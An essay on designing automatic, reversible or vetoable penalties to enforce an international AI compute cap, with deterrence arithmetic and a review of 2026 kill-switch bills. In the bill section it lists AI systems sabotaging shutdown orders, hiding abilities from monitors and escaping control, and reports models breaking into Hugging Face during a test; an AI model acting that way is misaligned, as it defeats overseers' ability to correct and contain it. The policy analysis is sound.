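Wars can begin because one government misjudges how another will respond. In a speech in January 1950, Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, described a defensive line in Asia that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and the United States went to war. Historians disagree about how much the speech mattered, but the North Korean and Soviet leaders seem to have underestimated the American response.

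A published automatic penalty could prevent this sort of mistake. Suppose that State B, in the same game, would punish 60% of violations, but State A guesses 20%. A therefore cheats, expecting to gain 2 points, but loses 4 on average. If the penalty were automatic and A could inspect the trigger, A would be much less likely to guess wrong.

Predictability could also make a penalty easier to accept. A's leaders might find it less humiliating to accept a penalty in a treaty they had signed than to give in to a rival's new threat. A would also have less reason to suspect a hostile plan, since B's government had not chosen when the penalty took effect. These are good arguments for an accurate trigger with a limited penalty. But a false trigger would make the penalty harder to accept, because A would be sure it had done nothing wrong while B trusted the machine.

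Horowitz is also optimistic because states may be more careful with AI when the stakes are high. The difficulty of fully testing AI is already a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. He adds that tired or angry people make deadly mistakes too, and that faster detection of missiles could give leaders more time to think. He expects people to overrate a new technology at first, then trust it less than it deserves, and eventually learn what it can do. He presents this as a theory, since there is hardly any evidence yet from AI in nuclear forces.

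This caution makes states less likely to build a dangerous trigger, but it does not make such a trigger safer. Two careful governments would probably automate only mild penalties, such as the loss of export licences, which are unlikely to start a war if imposed by mistake. If Horowitz is right about the stages, though, governments might trust a trigger most in its first years, when its new equipment would give the most false alarms.

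## Can a trigger be made safer and still deter?

An automatic trigger is dangerous mainly because nobody can stop it when it is wrong. Letting someone stop it would reduce that danger, but anyone who can stop a mistaken penalty can usually stop a deserved one too, and after a real violation both governments may want to. Each safeguard against error therefore restores some of the discretion that automation was supposed to remove.

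How much this weakens deterrence depends partly on the detectors. Let *c* be the chance of detecting a breach and *d* the share of deserved penalties that people would use the safeguard to drop. State A's chance of being punished for a breach is then *c*(1 − *d*), and in the earlier game it complies as long as that chance is above one-third. People could therefore drop up to 63% of deserved penalties before the threat failed if the detectors catch 90% of breaches, but only 33% if they catch half.

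A good safeguard stops most mistaken penalties and few deserved ones. The pair of detectors with a shared fault caught 90% of violations and had a 22% chance of punishing a compliant state within ten years. A safeguard that stopped 80% of mistaken penalties and 30% of deserved ones would cut the chance of punishing a compliant state to about 5%, and State A would still face a 63% chance of punishment for cheating. Giving State B's government the power to stop the penalty would work much less well, because in the game B prefers to drop the penalty whether or not the alarm is true.

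### Waiting before the penalty starts

A delay between an alarm and the penalty gives inspectors time to compare the alarm with other evidence. It also gives the two governments time to make a deal, which weakens the threat unless only the inspectors can stop the penalty during the delay. A week's delay is far too long if the aim is to stop a data centre with 50,000 H100s from finishing a 14-hour run.

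The treaty could instead pause the suspect job at once and delay only the penalty. Suppose each alarm pauses a site for two days while inspectors check it. Even with the single detector, which has a 1% monthly rate of false alarms, an innocent site would lose only about 2.4 days in ten years. If the alarm was right, the pause would have stopped the job before it finished.

This needs a faster switch than a monthly licence. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, described one to Hall. Each chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. But a network fault lasting a few minutes would then stop every chip that depended on the signal.

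### Small steps and penalties that people can undo

If the penalty grows in steps, a mistake that inspectors catch early does little damage. Suppose the full penalty is 15 points, imposed in four weekly steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8, starting on the day A crosses the cap. If inspectors find an error within a week, A loses 1 point.

A quick violator also faces only a small penalty if the steps end when the run does. If a run continues for ten days past the cap, A loses 3 points but gains 5. If it continues for 15 days, A loses 7, which is more than it gains, so A would not start it. The schedule therefore deters slow violations but not fast ones, which are more worrying. Tying each step to the size of the breach would fix this, but a large miscount would then bring a large penalty immediately.

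Reversible penalties limit the damage from errors that inspectors find late, though they can't restore lost computing time. Inspectors need evidence to decide whether to reverse a penalty. The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that would let the government order companies to shut down dangerous AI systems, would require those companies to preserve the model's weights and operating records. A treaty should probably require violators to preserve the same evidence, even if they had to delete the model later.

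The bill combines both ideas. It tells the Homeland Security Secretary to consider a graduated set of measures:

- slowing a system down or limiting its users and computing power
- disabling one of its abilities
- suspending it or shutting it down
- moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version

The last of these would help with the hospital problem, because an older model could keep reading scans while the newer one was off. But somebody has to install and test the backup before the emergency.

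### Switching the trigger on only in a crisis

The Soviet General Staff would have switched Perimeter on only in a crisis, so most of the time an error could not have set it off. The same precaution would help with an AI cap. A single detector that was on for all of a ten-year agreement had a 70% chance of punishing a compliant state. If it were on for only 12 of the 120 months, the chance would fall to 11%. But crises bring cyberattacks, outages and hurried repairs. If false alarms were five times as common as usual in those 12 months, the chance would be 46%.

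Arming a trigger is a choice, but B has more reason to arm it than to punish a breach afterwards. When B arms the device, A has not yet cheated, so the threat can still change A's behaviour. B can also hope that the penalty, which would harm B too, will never be carried out.

B would find it hard to know when to arm the trigger. Soviet leaders could expect some political tension before a nuclear war, but A could start a forbidden run without any such warning, and would have good reason to do it while the trigger was off. B could arm the trigger on some earlier sign, such as A expelling inspectors or buying far more chips than it had declared. But a careful violator would avoid giving those signs, and an innocent state might see the arming as a threat.

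### How many parties should it take to stop a penalty?

Letting the United States and China cancel a penalty by agreement would do almost nothing to protect its credibility, because after a breach both would be better off cancelling it. Other states would have to take part in the decision, and the number of votes needed makes a large difference.

Suppose a penalty goes ahead unless enough of five outside states vote to stop it. Each state judges the evidence separately and votes to stop a mistaken penalty 90% of the time. But each also votes to stop a deserved penalty 40% of the time, because it values its trade with the violator.

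| Votes needed to stop the penalty | Mistaken penalties stopped | Deserved penalties stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One state decides alone | 90% | 40% |
| Three of five | 99% | 32% |
| Four of five | 92% | 9% |
| All five | 59% | 1% |

Requiring four votes out of five is both safer and more credible than relying on a single decision-maker, because a group can tell real breaches from false ones better than any of its members. Making a trigger safer therefore doesn't always make it less credible.

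That depends on the five states voting independently. EU finance ministers protected each other in 2003 because each might need the favour returned. If all five states voted as a bloc, every row would be the same as the first. It also depends on who sits on the panel. If A and B held two of the five seats and always voted to stop the penalty, a four-vote rule would drop 35% of deserved penalties. With detectors that caught half of all violations, A's chance of punishment would then be just under the one-third needed to deter it. Yet the United States and China would be reluctant to leave the decision to five other countries, and MIRI's draft instead gives the United States and China a veto each.

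The default matters as much as the number of votes. When four of the five states must vote to block a penalty, 91% of deserved penalties go ahead, and so do 8% of mistaken ones. If four votes were needed to impose a penalty instead, almost no mistaken penalties would get through, but only 34% of deserved ones would. Snapback made the penalty the default, and sanctions on Iran returned despite objections from Russia and China. With that default, however, a divided council can't stop a mistaken penalty either.

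### Four designs compared

The ratings below are rough judgements, and they assume a dispute between two great powers.

| Design | Credibility | Cost of a false trigger | Openness to deception | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | Low: the injured state would often rather let a breach pass | Low: leaders can check an alarm before acting on it | Moderate: a forger has to persuade officials, but a violator can exploit their doubts | Moderate: the violator may misjudge the response |
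| Default with veto | Moderate: deadlock favours the penalty, but governments still have to apply it | Moderate: a divided council can let an error through, and a later vote can end it | Moderate: a forger has to fool the sensors and several governments | Fairly low: the notice period leaves time to talk |
| Automatic but reversible chip shutdown | High for chips with sound locks, since nobody has to vote; much lower for hidden chips | Moderate: mostly lost computing time, but far more if hospitals or air defences use the chips | High: the rule treats a good forgery like a real breach | Moderate: a sudden shutdown can look like an attack, though an expiring licence is less alarming |
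| Automatic force | Very high, if the rival can see that nobody can call it off | Extreme: an unprovoked attack that nobody can undo | High: one successful forgery could start a war | Very high: the target has reason to retaliate or to destroy the trigger first |

If detectors catch half of all violations and B, as before, punishes a fifth of the breaches it detects when it has full discretion, A's chance of punishment is 10%. The chance rises to 46% with a default and a four-vote veto, and to 50% with either automatic design, so the default achieves most of what automation can. But if there were a 40% chance that governments refused to apply the sanctions, as Russia and China did, the 46% would fall to 27%, and A would cheat. Chips that stop working by themselves avoid this weakness.

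Automatic force doesn't raise the chance of punishment any further, but it adds a heavier penalty and can reach chips that have no locks, provided somebody has found them. The case for it is strongest against a hidden data centre, but the evidence there is likely to be poorest because nobody has inspected the building.

### Is a reversible penalty only discretion postponed?

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that a reversible shutdown changes very little. Suppose A breaks the cap and its chips stop. A's companies want them back, and so do B's companies that rent them. B's government, which was reluctant to punish anyone, now has to decide whether to keep the penalty. Without automation, it would have faced the same decision a day earlier. A can foresee the pardon as easily as it could foresee inaction, so it cheats. The Glenn Amendment supports the sceptic, since Congress began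 to undo its automatic sanctions after nine weeks.

The best reply is that the burden of acting now falls on whoever wants to lift the penalty. Under full discretion, a government can ignore a breach by doing nothing. Once the chips are off, they stay off until someone proposes restoring them, finds the votes, and explains in public why a state that broke the agreement should have its computers back. Delays caused by quarrels, elections and slow paperwork therefore prolong the punishment instead of helping the violator avoid it.

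The AI Kill Switch Act shows how a law can place that burden. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. But the Secretary would still have to choose to issue the order, while a treaty trigger would also have to start the penalty automatically.

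The strength of the reply depends on how long a pardon takes. In the earlier game, A gains by cheating if it expects to bear less than a third of the penalty. A treaty could therefore forbid any pardon in the first two months of a six-month shutdown. To protect innocent states, it could let inspectors end the penalty at any time if they found that no breach had occurred.

Governments that wanted to forgive A would then press the inspectors to find an innocent explanation. They might well succeed, given that two American presidents certified year after year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. So the sceptic is partly right, because inspectors still have some discretion in deciding the facts. But it is harder to get several independent inspectors to declare that a real violation never happened than to ignore it. The reply is weakest if everyone with a say wants the chips turned back on, and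 much stronger if a pardon needs the consent of states that gain nothing from it.

### Who would hold the switch under current proposals?

The kill-switch proposals of 2026 concern domestic emergencies, in which a government orders a company to stop a misbehaving AI system. They are not designed to punish a state for breaking a treaty, but they show whom lawmakers would trust with a switch and how much discretion they would allow.

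Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The Homeland Security Secretary would hold the power, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. The Secretary could act after any of these incidents:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- a system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage
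- a system hides its abilities or actions from its monitors
- a system escapes its developer's control and pursues a goal of its own

Under Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill, defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

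The bill would miss most violations of a cap. It covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, so it would not cover a secret government project. Development must also have used more than $100 million worth of computing, which buys about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour. That is nearly 60 times the cap in MIRI's draft. A forbidden model that behaved perfectly would also not count as an incident.

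Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill might not cover that breach. As Broadband Breakfast points out, it excludes incidents during structured testing, and the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. A treaty that exempted research would have a similar gap, and a state could describe almost any training run as research.

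There are at least two other bills, one in the Senate and one from Representative Tom Kean. Feldgoise and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington link to both.

On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which asked officials for advice on whether to require a shutdown switch for the most advanced AI models, with independent organisations regularly checking that it worked. The officials' recommendations, released on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

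That cap is closer to a treaty limit than anything in the House bill, since it restricts what a company may develop and not just how its systems behave. But the shutdown power would apply only if a company refused to contain a dangerous system itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The power also needs a new state law. Legislators can propose one from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly.

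In September, the British government rejected calls for a kill switch. The headline of Hale's (2026) report, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the argument that systems "created in the US" would overwhelm people anyway. This is a reasonable objection to a switch that only one country has, but a weaker one to a treaty that puts switches in both leading countries.

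Several analysts think lawmakers have left out the hardest practical questions. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published on the legal website Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it remains unclear who would pull the trigger, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. According to the CSET analysis, the person with technical control of a switch may not be the developer. Before giving an order, officials would have to work out where the incident started, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them. A treaty could settle some of this in advance by listing the contact and the switch for every declared site, but it could not do this for hidden sites.

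An order may fail even if it reaches the right person. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that American officials could not currently cut the power to a runaway system both quickly and legally. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection but kept running on backup power. The proposals they reviewed concentrate on who should make the decision and neglect how to carry it out.

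The finding concerns emergencies inside the United States, but it exposes a weakness in using power cuts to enforce a cap. If a government told an operator to keep running, outsiders who managed to cut the grid connection might achieve nothing until the generators ran out of fuel.

Having a kill switch does not make anyone want to use it, either. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown harms competitiveness and disrupts operations. This is the same credibility problem, but within a single country and without a rival. None of the proposals solves it, because each gives officials a new power and leaves them free not to use it. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen have the opposite worry in their Washington Examiner article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will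 cause it* (2026), which dismisses the idea as good science fiction but bad policy.

### What would the Trump–Xi understanding rule out?

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent reported an understanding on military AI, the one relevant statement from the two leading powers. He told CNBC that, under it, neither country should start a "major military operation" without "a human being involved". AsiaOne also quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The understanding is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

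Taken at face value, it would rule out automatic force, the last design in the table. Neither country could let a compute meter trigger a missile strike on a data centre, or give an AI enforcer control of its armed forces. It would not affect expiring chip licences, export controls or sanctions that start by default, since none of these is a military operation. AI monitors could still flag violations, and an AI judge could still issue findings that led to economic penalties.

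The wording is open to dispute. Sabotaging a training run with malware might or might not be a "major" operation. "Involved" is even vaguer. A system like Perimeter would arguably meet the requirement, because it could not launch unless an officer in a bunker allowed it, even if the officer's only information came from the machine. A government might even claim that a person was involved because someone had written the rule years earlier.

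This is also Bessent's account of a conversation, and he described no way for either side to check that the other complies. If both governments comply, a treaty could still threaten strikes as a last resort, but a leader would have to order each one, and the rival would know that the leader might prefer not to.
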